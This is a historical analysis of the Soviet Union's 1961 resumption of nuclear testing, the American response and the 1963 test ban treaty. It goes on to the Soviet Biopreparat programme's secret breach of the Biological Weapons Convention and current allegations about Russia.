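The military wanted atmospheric tests from the start. At the end of September, *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara* gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff's view that only a country that tests has a chance to discover and exploit surprises. The president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, disagreed. He told the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that he saw no critical need for atmospheric tests, and cited the Panofsky panel's finding that most of the testing could be done underground at greater cost. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 1 December Kennedy approved preparations for 27 atmospheric tests but reserved his final decision.

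Brown and Wiesner then argued the case in letters to the president, which the State Department printed in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. Brown put most weight on high-altitude explosions. The United States needed to know how far from an incoming warhead a defensive explosion could still destroy it, and how long such explosions would blind radar. He proposed two tests, one of 1.45 megatons at 400 kilometres and one of 165 kilotons at 50 kilometres. Other tests would roughly double the yield of the Atlas and Titan I missile warheads, or provide much lighter warheads for new missiles.

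Brown conceded that no one or two of the weapon tests could justify resuming atmospheric testing. He also thought that failing to make warheads two or even five times lighter was unlikely to endanger deterrence. But he thought the whole set of tests, together with the danger of a growing lag, did justify resumption. Wiesner accepted most of Brown's technical account but concluded that resumption was not justified. He argued that the light warheads could be tested underground if the government accepted some delay, and that doubling the yield of the largest missiles had little military value. Carl Kaysen, another White House adviser, wrote that a postponement would reduce a safety margin whose proper size nobody knew. He also wrote, in *Memorandum from Kaysen to President Kennedy*, that no one in the government wanted to give up atmospheric testing for good, so the choice was essentially one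 of timing.

Kennedy was more worried about what the Soviet Union might do next. When he met Macmillan in Bermuda on 21 December, the British scientist William Penney told them that the United States still had a slight advantage. Penney said the United States would fall behind in two or three years if it held back while the Soviet Union tested again, and that the greatest danger was in missile defence. An order to stop would delay American work for longer than the halt itself, because the laboratories would decay. Macmillan appealed for one more attempt at disarmament. Kennedy, who called himself a "great anti-tester", agreed that any Soviet edge was not yet decisive, but he feared what the American position would be in 1964 and said, "We could not get taken twice."

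Bundy's February 1962 summary, *The President's Review of the Atmospheric Testing Problem*, repeated this argument. The president's advisers agreed that the Soviet Union might make very significant advances in anti-missile weapons if it carried out another series and the United States did not test. The argument would have held even if the first series had gained the Soviet Union little, because the Soviet Union had prepared in secret and resumed testing without warning, and this had made American leaders unwilling to rely on its restraint.

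On 2 March 1962 Kennedy announced that the United States would resume atmospheric tests in late April unless the Soviet Union first signed a test ban. The first explosion near Christmas Island came on 25 April, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing. The Soviet Union began its second series in August. Because the Americans had already resumed, the second series does not show what the Soviet Union would have done if they had held back.

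### What the American tests achieved

The Defense Atomic Support Agency lists 36 US tests in the Pacific, the last on 4 November 1962. Their total yield was roughly 38 megatons, about a sixth of what the Soviet Union exploded at Novaya Zemlya in its two series. In one test, a submarine fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead. Others checked designs that the United States had certified for service without knowing their exact yield.

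The United States had difficulty with its high-altitude tests. The editors' notes to the *Memorandum for the Record* by McCone (1962) date the first successful shot, Starfish Prime, to 8 July 1962. Two attempts at another shot, Bluegill, failed during launch in July and October, and range crews had to destroy the missiles. The United States still gained more data than the Soviet Union, having conducted ten tests above 100,000 feet by July 1963 to the Soviet Union's six. Intelligence officials nevertheless thought that neither side could be confident of any missile defence it designed from the results, and the danger that had done most to persuade Kennedy had not appeared.

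In four of the Pacific tests, the Livermore laboratory tried a new design called Ripple, intended to give a very large yield for its weight with little fallout. In a 2021 article cited in BestRef's *Operation Dominic*, Jon Grams calls it the world's most advanced high-yield thermonuclear weapon design. The United States never put it into service. Developing it further would have required more megaton explosions in the atmosphere, which the 1963 treaty banned, and the armed forces increasingly wanted smaller warheads.

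The director of central intelligence (DCI, 1963) gave the fullest comparison of the two sides in a briefing to the Joint Chiefs on 30 July 1963. The figures below are yield-to-weight ratios, in kilotons per pound, for hydrogen warheads that each side could put into service.

| Warhead weight (pounds) | US before 1961 | US after 1962 | USSR before 1961 | USSR after 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.0 (unproven until 1962) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
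| 2,000 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 4,000 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 6,000 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | no modern design | 2.9 |
| 25,000 | no modern design | no modern design | no modern design | 4.0 |

Before the tests, American and Soviet warheads weighing 2,000 pounds had almost equal yields. Afterwards, the American warhead had nearly twice the yield of the Soviet one. The Soviet Union narrowed the American lead at 4,000 pounds and overtook the United States at 6,000. It was also ahead at 10,000 pounds, and the United States had no modern design at the heaviest weights. The Panofsky panel had predicted in 1961 that both countries would soon reach about the same level if they resumed testing. By 1963 this was broadly true for weapons between 2 and 10 megatons, but not for lighter or heavier ones.

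A bomb's military value rose more slowly than its yield. According to the DCI's charts, a 1.2-megaton explosion would severely damage a silo for the American Minuteman missile from up to 0.43 miles away, and a 100-megaton explosion from up to 1.9 miles. An explosion more than 80 times as powerful would reach only about four and a half times as far. The DCI concluded that a missile force would gain more from better accuracy than from higher yield. The Soviet Union probably also had no missile that could carry a 100-megaton warhead to the United States, although it was developing larger rockets.

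### Warheads and missiles in 1961 and 1963

The strategic balance depended much more on the number of weapons than on these ratios. By declassified American figures, the United States had about 22,000 nuclear warheads of all kinds in 1961 and 28,000 in 1963. Outside estimates put the Soviet stockpile at about 2,500 in 1961 and a little over 4,000 in 1963. The United States had nearly nine times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1961 and almost seven times as many in 1963, although its lead grew by about 4,000 warheads.

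The gap in long-range missiles widened further. By the usual estimates, the United States had about 60 intercontinental missiles in 1961 and more than 400 in 1963, while the Soviet Union went from a few dozen at most to about 100. These totals exclude submarine missiles, in which the United States also had a large lead. Most of the American increase came from Minuteman missiles. In March 1961, before the Soviet tests, Kennedy had decided to build them faster. The Director of Central Intelligence added that most Soviet missile sites still lacked hardened silos, which made them easier to destroy.

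What designers learned from the tests made more powerful warheads possible for these forces, according to the intelligence tables attached to the briefing. The possible yield of the American Atlas D missile's warhead rose from about 1.5 to 3.7 megatons. For the SS-7, which the Soviet Union was then deploying in quantity, it rose from 3 megatons to between 5 and 5.8. The United States had less need of the improvement because it had so many more missiles.

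### The political cost and the treaty of 1963

The tests did less political damage to the Soviet Union than Western governments had hoped. Leaders of non-aligned countries opened a conference in Belgrade on the day of the first test, but did not condemn the Soviet Union by name, which angered Kennedy. The UN General Assembly was more critical. On 27 October 1961 it voted 87 to 11 to appeal to the Soviet Union not to explode its 50-megaton bomb, but the Soviet Union exploded it three days later.

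The Soviet tests also made it less politically damaging for the United States to resume testing. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, Rusk expected atmospheric testing to harm the United States abroad and to damage the coming disarmament conference. But he noted that many people abroad already expected the United States to resume. The United States would not have had this advantage if it had ended the moratorium itself.

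The disarmament conference opened in Geneva in March 1962 and soon returned to the old disagreement over inspecting underground sites. In August the United States and Britain offered a choice between a full ban with inspections and a ban that left out underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected both. After the Cuban missile crisis in October brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged letters on a full ban but could not agree on the number of inspections.

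In June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised not to test in the atmosphere while other states refrained. Negotiators there dropped underground tests from the agreement and finished it on 25 July. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and it came into force in October. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty needed no inspectors because other countries could usually detect such explosions from abroad.

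The 1961 and 1962 tests probably made it easier for both sides to accept the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. Both countries had just tested their most urgent large weapons and could still test smaller ones underground. Khalturin and colleagues report that the Soviet Union had suspended most tunnelling at Novaya Zemlya to finish its atmospheric tests, and resumed it in August 1963, just before signing the treaty. Fear of fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis also mattered, so the tests were at most one cause.

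American officials disagreed about which side would gain under the treaty. Cameron recounts that McNamara told the Senate it could increase American superiority. The Director of Central Intelligence expected that the Soviet Union could overcome the American lead in light warheads with years of unlimited underground testing. But underground testing could not help the United States catch up in the largest weapons, because explosions that large could not be contained.

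### Readiness after 1963

The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States would not be caught unprepared again. Steeves (2020), in *Ready, Set, Getting to Go*, traces the resulting safeguards directly to the Soviet resumption of testing in 1961. They originally required the government to continue a full programme of underground tests, maintain strong weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric testing and improve its means of detecting other countries' tests. Later governments adapted them to new treaties and added intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes. The safeguards allowed the United States to keep limiting its tests without losing its test organisation, as it had in 1959 and 1960.

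The United States now allows itself much more time to prepare for a test. It last exploded a nuclear device in 1992, and a directive that President Clinton signed in November 1993, after a Chinese test, requires it to be able to test again within two to three years. In 1961, when critics thought it badly unprepared, it carried out an underground test in two weeks, though the laboratories then had devices ready and staff who had tested only three years earlier. Steeves doubts that the country could carry out a complex test even within the time the directive allows. Experienced people have retired, equipment has decayed, and Las Vegas has grown closer to the Nevada site. Simply exploding an existing weapon in an old shaft to show resolve would be easier than carrying out a test that produced useful data.

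The United States has tried to replace test explosions with computer simulation and experiments that produce no nuclear yield. Simulation reduces the advantage a rival would gain from testing first, at least for weapons that resemble proven designs. It is most useful to the country with the most test data, and the United States has conducted over 1,000 tests, more than any other country.

The question of resuming nuclear tests arose again in October 2025, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, is responsible for nuclear tests, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. On 5 November, Russian President Vladimir Putin told officials to draft proposals on possible preparations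 for nuclear tests. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov recommended starting preparations at Novaya Zemlya immediately. In *Experts* (Losey 2025), specialists warned that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up.

The United States does not appear to have resumed nuclear explosions since then. In November 2026, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (Bolt, 2026) reported that Luckey, who founded the arms company Anduril, was urging it to do so. On 30 September, the government's nuclear weapons agency had set off a large conventional explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to allegations that China is secretly testing in underground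 cavities, which muffle the shock. A week after the explosion, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the American government was seeking such visits with China. These might reveal preparations for tests, which the Americans had failed to act on in 1961, as well as explosions.

### What the Soviet resumption gained

On the day the moratorium ended, the Soviet Union was ahead in test preparations but not in warheads. It could begin a full atmospheric series at once, while the United States needed almost eight months. According to figures from the Director of Central Intelligence, American designs were at least as good as Soviet ones in every weight class where either side had a modern design, though the United States had not yet proven its 600-pound warhead.

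The Soviet Union kept part of what it gained in those eight months. Two years later it still led in the heaviest weapons, and the United States never caught up in that class because the treaty banned the tests it would have needed. The United States never fell behind in light warheads. The Soviet gain looks smaller still when compared with what would have happened without any agreement. The Bethe panel had expected the Soviet Union to improve faster than the United States if both kept testing, so the moratorium had probably delayed much of the progress the Soviet Union made in 1961 and 1962.

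The extra capability won the Soviet Union no concession over Berlin, the crisis during which Khrushchev had resumed testing. On 17 October 1961, midway through the test series, he dropped his year-end deadline for a peace treaty with East Germany, and Western troops stayed in the city. The United States still had more missiles and warheads. Khrushchev tried to offset that lead a year later by placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which suggests that he was not satisfied with what the tests had achieved.

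## Biopreparat and the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, a few months after its leaders had approved a huge expansion of their own programme. They hid the programme for most of the next two decades. The treaty survived. Kiribati joined in May 2025 (Lele, *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2025), and the parties met in Geneva that December (UNODA, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025). The case therefore shows what a violator can gain by cheating in secret while the ban remains in force and the violator's main rival complies.

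### What the convention bans

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of germ weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. Article I of the 1972 convention closed that gap by committing its parties never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans the means of delivering them. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, an article from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, points out that the drafters made purpose the test instead of listing banned substances. The ban therefore covers inventions that nobody had thought of in 1972, but it also means that a laboratory can be breaking the law while another with the same germ and equipment is not, because their purposes differ.

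The convention has no inspectors. Britain's original draft banned research and provided for on-site checks, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to the US Congress). A party that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the late 1980s the parties began exchanging annual reports on their laboratories, and the Soviet Union declared a purely defensive programme in its reports.

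The United States had given up its offensive programme by the time it signed the convention. President Nixon announced the decision on 25 November 1969, and the army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. American officials thought the weapons had little military use, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also had reassuring intelligence. According to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, the CIA judged in 1969 that the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons because their effects were slow and unpredictable and the Soviet population was vulnerable to them.

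Smithson calls this CIA assessment far off the mark, and it was a poor guide to the next twenty years. It was more accurate about 1969, since Smithson also writes that Soviet commanders had come to think biological weapons less important by the late 1960s, as their nuclear forces grew. The CIA wrongly assumed that they would continue to think so.

### A weapons programme with a civilian front

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but some officials in the Defence Ministry had come to see the effort as a failure. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the programme's revival to genetic engineering, which American scientists were then inventing. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, urged the leadership in 1970 or early 1971 to apply the new methods to weapons. Leitenberg dates the Central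 Committee's approval to the end of 1971. The Soviet Union was therefore already planning to break the convention when it signed, and was in breach from the day the convention came into force in March 1975.

By Smithson's account, the Soviet leadership issued two secret decrees, one in 1971 that launched the new programme and one in 1973 that created Biopreparat to carry out much of the work. Officially, Biopreparat was a civilian association of laboratories and factories in the medical and microbiological industries, and many of its plants did make medicines and veterinary products, some for export. But it answered to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, the military department in charge of biological weapons, which also funded it and supplied most of its staff.

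Other parts of the state had their own shares of the work. The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw all Soviet weapons development, was important in keeping the programme going. The KGB guarded the sites and watched the staff, and the Justice Ministry set aside special courts for any legal case involving them. Smithson gives these estimates of the people employed:

| Organisation | Main task | Staff on the weapons programme |
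|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Research and production under civilian cover | 30,000 |
| Defence Ministry, 15th Directorate | Direction, military institutes, testing | 15,000 |
| Agriculture Ministry | Weapons against crops and livestock | 10,000 |
| Health Ministry, Academy of Sciences and others | Supporting research | no figure |
| Whole programme | | about 65,000 |

The figures leave about 10,000 people for the bodies in the fourth row. The figures depend heavily on one witness, Biopreparat's former deputy director Ken Alibek, and include technicians and engineers as well as scientists. Biopreparat accounts for less than half the total, but even it was far larger than Iraq's biological weapons programme of the 1980s, which Smithson estimates employed about 500 people.

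Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the facilities were "mobilization" plants, which could start mass production within a year if the leadership expected a major war. This standby capacity needed much less concealment than a permanent stockpile of the same size.

The program's cost is less certain than the size of its staff. Smithson reports that in the winter of 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, approved a five-year, $1 billion plan for new agents and two new production plants. That is about $3,000 a year for each of the 65,000 staff, so the plan probably paid for expansion and left out much of the running cost. Dollar figures for Soviet spending are rough because the state set its own prices and wages. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, thought biological weapons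 cost a small fraction of what other arms did.

Few employees knew the programme's purpose. Smithson describes four levels of secrecy. New recruits believed they were doing ordinary research, though they had orders not to discuss it with the laboratory next door. Employees at the second level were told that their work would defend the country against an American programme. They did not learn that the Soviet programme was offensive until they reached the third level. At Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees held the highest clearance.

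### Why the Soviet Union broke the ban

Zilinskas finds several reasons for the decision. Officers from the old programme wanted to save their organisation, and the existing civilian microbiology industry could serve as cover. The armed forces habitually copied new Western technology. The General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in strategic weapons and was preparing for a possible war with China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969. The programme also had a good chance of staying secret because the convention had no inspectors.

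The scientists had a motive of their own. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, had suppressed geneticists with the leadership's support, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas cannot vouch for the quotation. Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the most influential person behind the decision, and several said that he had no personal interest in weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side, had a more direct interest, because colleagues wanted to shut his programme down.

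If this account is right, American restraint could not have removed the whole motive for the Soviet program, because Ovchinnikov needed funds for molecular biology whatever the Americans did. But he still had to give the generals a military reason, and the natural one was that the United States would turn genetic engineering into weapons.

Many Soviet officials seem to have believed that the United States still had an offensive biological weapons programme. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited the former American weapons laboratories, which the US government was converting to cancer research, and complained that the tour was superficial. At compulsory briefings, the KGB told staff in the secret Soviet laboratories that the American programme was continuing, though some of them took this for crude propaganda. Zilinskas thinks that the most senior intelligence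 officers must have known that the Americans had stopped, but may not have told anyone else. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped the armed forces get money from the Politburo.

False information from the United States made this suspicion more plausible. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army misled Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological weapons. They continued after Nixon's announcement, and a double agent passed on the claim that a secret offensive programme was still running. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of the year. The Central Committee approved the new Soviet programme a few months later, so the timing is consistent with the idea that American deception provoked the Soviet breach.

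Leitenberg does not believe that story. The Central Committee documents he obtained never mention the American messages, and Soviet intelligence never found a site of the supposed American work. He also interviewed Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior weapons scientists, and concluded that the deception had not affected the decision. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book, is less firm and says that the deception may have reinforced an existing belief.

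The documents are weak evidence because they date from 1986 to 1992, and the decision was made in 1971. The interviews are stronger evidence, though few people knew how the leadership had reached the decision. The false messages probably helped people who already wanted the programme, but the Soviet Union would probably have gone ahead without the messages, since it had started its first programme in 1928, when neither the United States nor Germany had one.

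### How the secret came out

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, after staff failed to replace a ventilation filter. More than 60 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. According to Smithson, the authorities moved the patients to a single hospital and let nobody attend the funerals. They also bulldozed or repaved large parts of the military site.

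Within a year of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, American intelligence had accounts from four Soviet informants. The most useful informant was a doctor who knew that the patients' symptoms did not fit infected meat, which Soviet officials blamed for the outbreak. The United States repeatedly asked for an explanation, and Soviet diplomats replied that such questions were harming the convention. In 1988 Soviet health officials toured American cities to present the meat theory, and some scientists found it plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. After the Soviet Union fell, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk, and in 1994 the team published a map showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the city's military laboratory.

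Even after a cloud of anthrax spread over a large city, outsiders could not establish for more than a decade whether the Soviet Union was breaching the convention. They could not visit the site. Even if they had proved that the laboratory handled anthrax, the Soviet government could have said that it was working on a vaccine, which the convention allows. Western intelligence had little other evidence. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, as the Federation of American Scientists quotes them, describe what it knew in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value".

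In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and revealed to British and American officials what Biopreparat was. The two governments protested jointly to Moscow, usually dated to May 1990, though Leitenberg testified that it happened in mid-March. By July 1991 President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and their officials had raised the matter as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that there was an offensive programme, but Politburo papers show that he knew there was. Politburo members had discussed the programme since November 1986, and proposed to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else.

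Alibek helped prepare the answer to the joint protest. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he recalls taking it to a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, who said he knew none of it was true.

The United States and Britain kept their protests private. They needed Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and on much larger arms treaties, and they did not want to weaken him when he was already losing control of the country. Iklé was right to doubt that violators would be punished, since the two governments had a senior defector's testimony and still imposed no penalty.

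Boris Yeltsin, Russia's leader after the Soviet Union dissolved, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Leitenberg says the United States forced the admission, and that Yeltsin also acknowledged that work had continued until March of that year. He ordered the programme to end in April. He also promised to dismiss the generals in charge, but they stayed in their posts. Alibek defected to the United States that autumn, and because he had seen the whole programme, his account went much further than Pasechnik's. In September 1992, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military biological laboratories to visits. Its negotiators then argued over the terms until the talks ended in 1996 without the promised visits.

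### The value of a weapon that nobody knew about

According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union had tested 13 biological agents and the means of delivering them by 1990, but its stockpiles held only older strains that had not been genetically modified. Smithson writes that scientists had made weapons from a few of the new strains by then. Both accounts can be true if the armed forces had tested these weapons without stockpiling them. Either way, the research that had justified the 1971 expansion had barely reached the armed forces when the money ran out twenty years later.

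The arsenal also had a limited range. The Soviet Union planned to deliver its biological weapons from medium bombers, which could reach no part of the United States except Alaska. Alibek said that the armed forces had also assigned such weapons to the SS-18, their largest intercontinental missile, and Smithson repeats this. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that nobody had completed or tested a biological warhead for it. They are more convincing, because they compared many witnesses, and American intelligence did not believe the SS-18 had such a warhead either. Without one, the Soviet Union could use the weapons against Europe or China but hardly against the United States.

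How the Soviet Union meant to use its biological weapons is unclear. Alibek described a doctrine that assigned separate categories of weapon to enemy cities and to troops and bases well behind the front, with lists of targets for biological and nuclear attack. Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked every former weapons scientist they met about this, but none had held a high enough clearance to know. They could only repeat what military colleagues had let slip. Some thought the weapons were for killing the survivors of a nuclear war, and many expected the target to be China. The Defence Ministry's archives remain closed. Some doctrine probably existed, since the armed forces would hardly have sorted agents by purpose without one, but the details come only from Alibek, who was wrong, or at least unsupported, about the missiles. The CIA and the Pentagon also thought he had exaggerated how much the factories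 could make.

By the 1980s, the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, which could immediately destroy the same cities and bases that biological weapons could attack. Biological weapons would have added most to this arsenal when the aim was to disable an airfield or port without wrecking it, which Zilinskas considers a possible use in a European war.

The programme had no value as a deterrent. A state can frighten its rivals only with weapons they know or suspect it has, and after signing the convention the Soviet Union had to deny having any. Zilinskas counts the loss of deterrence among the disadvantages of secrecy. Saddam Hussein, whose programme Smithson also examines, understood this and told his officers that threatening to bomb an enemy could achieve more than bombing him. The Soviet Union got more deterrence from bluffing about its chemical weapons than from its real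 biological arsenal. Zilinskas describes how it misled American planners into believing that its chemical forces were superior, when they had only a minor place in its strategy.

Secrecy would have given the Soviet Union an advantage only in a war. Zilinskas thinks the chance of technological surprise was crucial to the decision, because an enemy unaware of a weapon cannot prepare vaccines or treatments against it. He believes the NATO countries would have been badly prepared. The generals may have hoped that after a nuclear war the Soviet Union would recover faster than the United States if Americans were also suffering from epidemics.

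This was a real gain in capability that lasted from the 1970s until Pasechnik defected, but its value is very hard to judge. The Soviet Union would have benefited from it only in a war that destroyed much of its own territory. Contagious diseases might also have spread back to its own people, whose hospitals would have been in ruins. Very few officers even on the General Staff knew about the programme, so most of the army could not have trained to exploit the weapons' effects.

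### Soviet biology

Ovchinnikov received the funding he had sought. Leading institutes of the Academy of Sciences took part in the weapons programme, and in 1974 the government followed its secret decree with a public one promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Soviet scientists who had missed a generation of genetics learned how to do genetic research. Smithson, who visited 16 of the former weapons sites, reports that Western scientists were appalled by the purpose of the work but impressed by what their hosts had achieved with poor equipment.

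The programme also isolated many of the country's best young biologists in closed towns. Few could travel abroad, and they could not talk freely even to colleagues in the same building. Their most important results were kept secret, so drug companies and hospitals could not use them. American universities and firms worked largely in the open. In 1982 the United States approved human insulin made by genetically altered bacteria, the first medicine of its kind. Although the Soviet Union had more people working on biological weapons than any other state, it never came close to leading the world in biotechnology.

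The weapons programme explains only part of that gap. Lysenko had already damaged Soviet biology, and Soviet industry was slow to turn laboratory work into products in other fields too. Ovchinnikov might also have been right that the leadership would not have paid for civilian biology alone. If so, the programme raised total spending on molecular biology but kept most of the benefit from the public. A Soviet government willing to spend the same money openly would have gained much more from it.

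Soviet biological weapons work harmed people before Sverdlovsk. Smithson attributes a 1971 smallpox outbreak at Aralsk, in Kazakhstan, to an open-air weapons test. The collapse of the Soviet economy also created a danger that thousands of unpaid specialists would sell what they knew. Iran tried hard to recruit some of them in 1997. About a dozen scientists are known to have gone there, half of them on short contracts and none from Biopreparat's four main institutes. Leitenberg concludes that virtually no proliferation took place. This was partly because the United States and the European Union paid to convert Biopreparat's laboratories to civilian work, which meant that compliant states helped fund the cleanup after the Soviet violation.

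### What the United States lost

The United States gave up nothing new by joining the convention. Nixon had ended the offensive programme more than two years before the United States signed, because his advisers saw little use for it. After that the Soviet Union had no rival in biological weapons. The United States never tried to catch up because it did not know the Soviet Union was pulling ahead.

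The United States also gave the Soviet programme some help before ending its own. Leitenberg finds that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 had a forerunner in the American programme before 1969, and that the Pentagon had been careless about what it published. American compliance with the convention did not cause this, since the American work came earlier, but a country that closes a weapons programme still has to protect its research records.

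The West's serious disadvantage was in defence against biological weapons. The convention allows research on vaccines and treatments, and the US Army kept a centre for it at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the American offensive programme had been based. The centre prepared mainly for familiar diseases, because nobody had told its staff what Biopreparat was doing. Vaccine was also in short supply. In the Gulf War of 1991, when American commanders feared that Iraq would use anthrax, about 150,000 of nearly 700,000 American troops were vaccinated against it. NATO would have been no better protected against a Soviet attack on Europe a few years earlier.

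An American offensive programme would not have removed this weakness, though it might have given defensive researchers more money and a better idea of what to look for. Better intelligence would have helped most. The United States could have bought far more vaccine without breaking any rule, and it did so later, once it knew about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes.

### Present allegations about Russia

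The United States says that the Soviet programme never really ended. According to The Washington Times (2025), the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) finds that Russia is violating the convention with an offensive programme that "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one. An article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs* describes the department's 2021 report as the first to make this assessment explicitly, but the 2005 report already said that Moscow "continues to maintain" an offensive programme, as quoted in Arms Control Today (2005).

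The public evidence is mostly about secrecy. In 2005 the department pointed to Russia's refusal to give information about its past and present work, and to the former weapons officials who still held influential posts. Three military laboratories from the Soviet programme remain closed to foreigners. Zilinskas assumes that they still have the old cultures and the instructions for using them. He and Leitenberg were alarmed in 2012, when Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons among the arms of the future and his defence minister promised to develop them. But Leitenberg says that nobody outside can know whether the laboratories continue offensive work. The United States may have better evidence that it keeps secret, but as of 2021 it had not formally raised the matter under the convention.

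Russia denies the history as well as the charge. After Putin came to power, it withdrew Yeltsin's admission, and it now officially maintains that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. It also accuses the United States, and in 2022 it complained to the Security Council about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for its draft resolution. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and ten members abstained.

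The argument resumed in June 2026, when the US Director of National Intelligence released documents on US-funded laboratories abroad. The Russian International Affairs Council puts the total at more than 120 in over 30 countries, with more than 40 in Ukraine. A week after the release, General Alexei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, called the documents further proof that Ukraine had broken the convention. Feshchuk reported his statement for the Russian news service Vesti in *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии*.

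Article I allows a laboratory to study dangerous germs for peaceful reasons, whoever pays for it, so the number of laboratories does not prove a breach. The council's own article describes the legal status of the work as an open question. It also repeats a claim that one Ukrainian site holds biological weapons left over from Soviet times. If that were true, Russia would have to reconcile those weapons with the claim that the Soviet Union had no offensive programme.

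Suspicion grew further in 2026, when European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with a toxin from dart frogs, as Giordano notes in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*. They have treated this as a breach of the ban on chemical weapons, though the biological convention also covers toxins. A poisoning needs only a tiny amount, so it is weak evidence that Russia has weapons for war.

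Around the beginning of October, a 28-year-old researcher died of an infection at an anti-plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia. The Soviet weapons programme had used such institutes to look for useful germs. Knox (2026), in *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*, reported that the United States had formally asked for details. By mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (2026), Russian officials had ruled out pneumonic plague and denied any failure of safety rules, but had not named the disease. The death may well have been an ordinary laboratory accident, but, as at Sverdlovsk, other governments have no right to inspect the site.

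The parties cannot learn much from the annual reports either. The Russian International Affairs Council counts 122 for 2025, a record, but only 100 for 2026, when Germany failed to send one for the first time in 40 years. The parties tried to negotiate inspections in the 1990s, but the United States refused to support the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors might expose defence and commercial secrets. The United States, which had also helped to leave inspections out of the convention in 1971, now accuses Russia of violating the convention.

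### What the Soviet Union gained

When its secret programme was exposed between 1989 and 1992, the Soviet Union was further ahead of its rival than any other violator or withdrawing state considered so far. It had tens of thousands of staff, tested weapons and factories ready to make more, while the United States had no offensive programme. Secret cheating had given the Soviet Union a head start of about 15 years. The convention was only partly to blame for this gap, because Nixon had closed the American programme before the convention existed. But Soviet membership helped persuade Western governments that there was no Soviet programme to match, and an openly declared one might have led the United States to restart its own.

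Most of that lead was gone within five years. By the mid-1990s Biopreparat had lost its funding, and foreign inspectors and aid officials were visiting many of its laboratories. How much survived in the three military laboratories is unknown. The United States never tried to match the Soviet Union in offensive weapons, so there is no catch-up time to measure. The Soviet lead ended because the Soviet state collapsed, and a richer violator might have kept its lead much longer.

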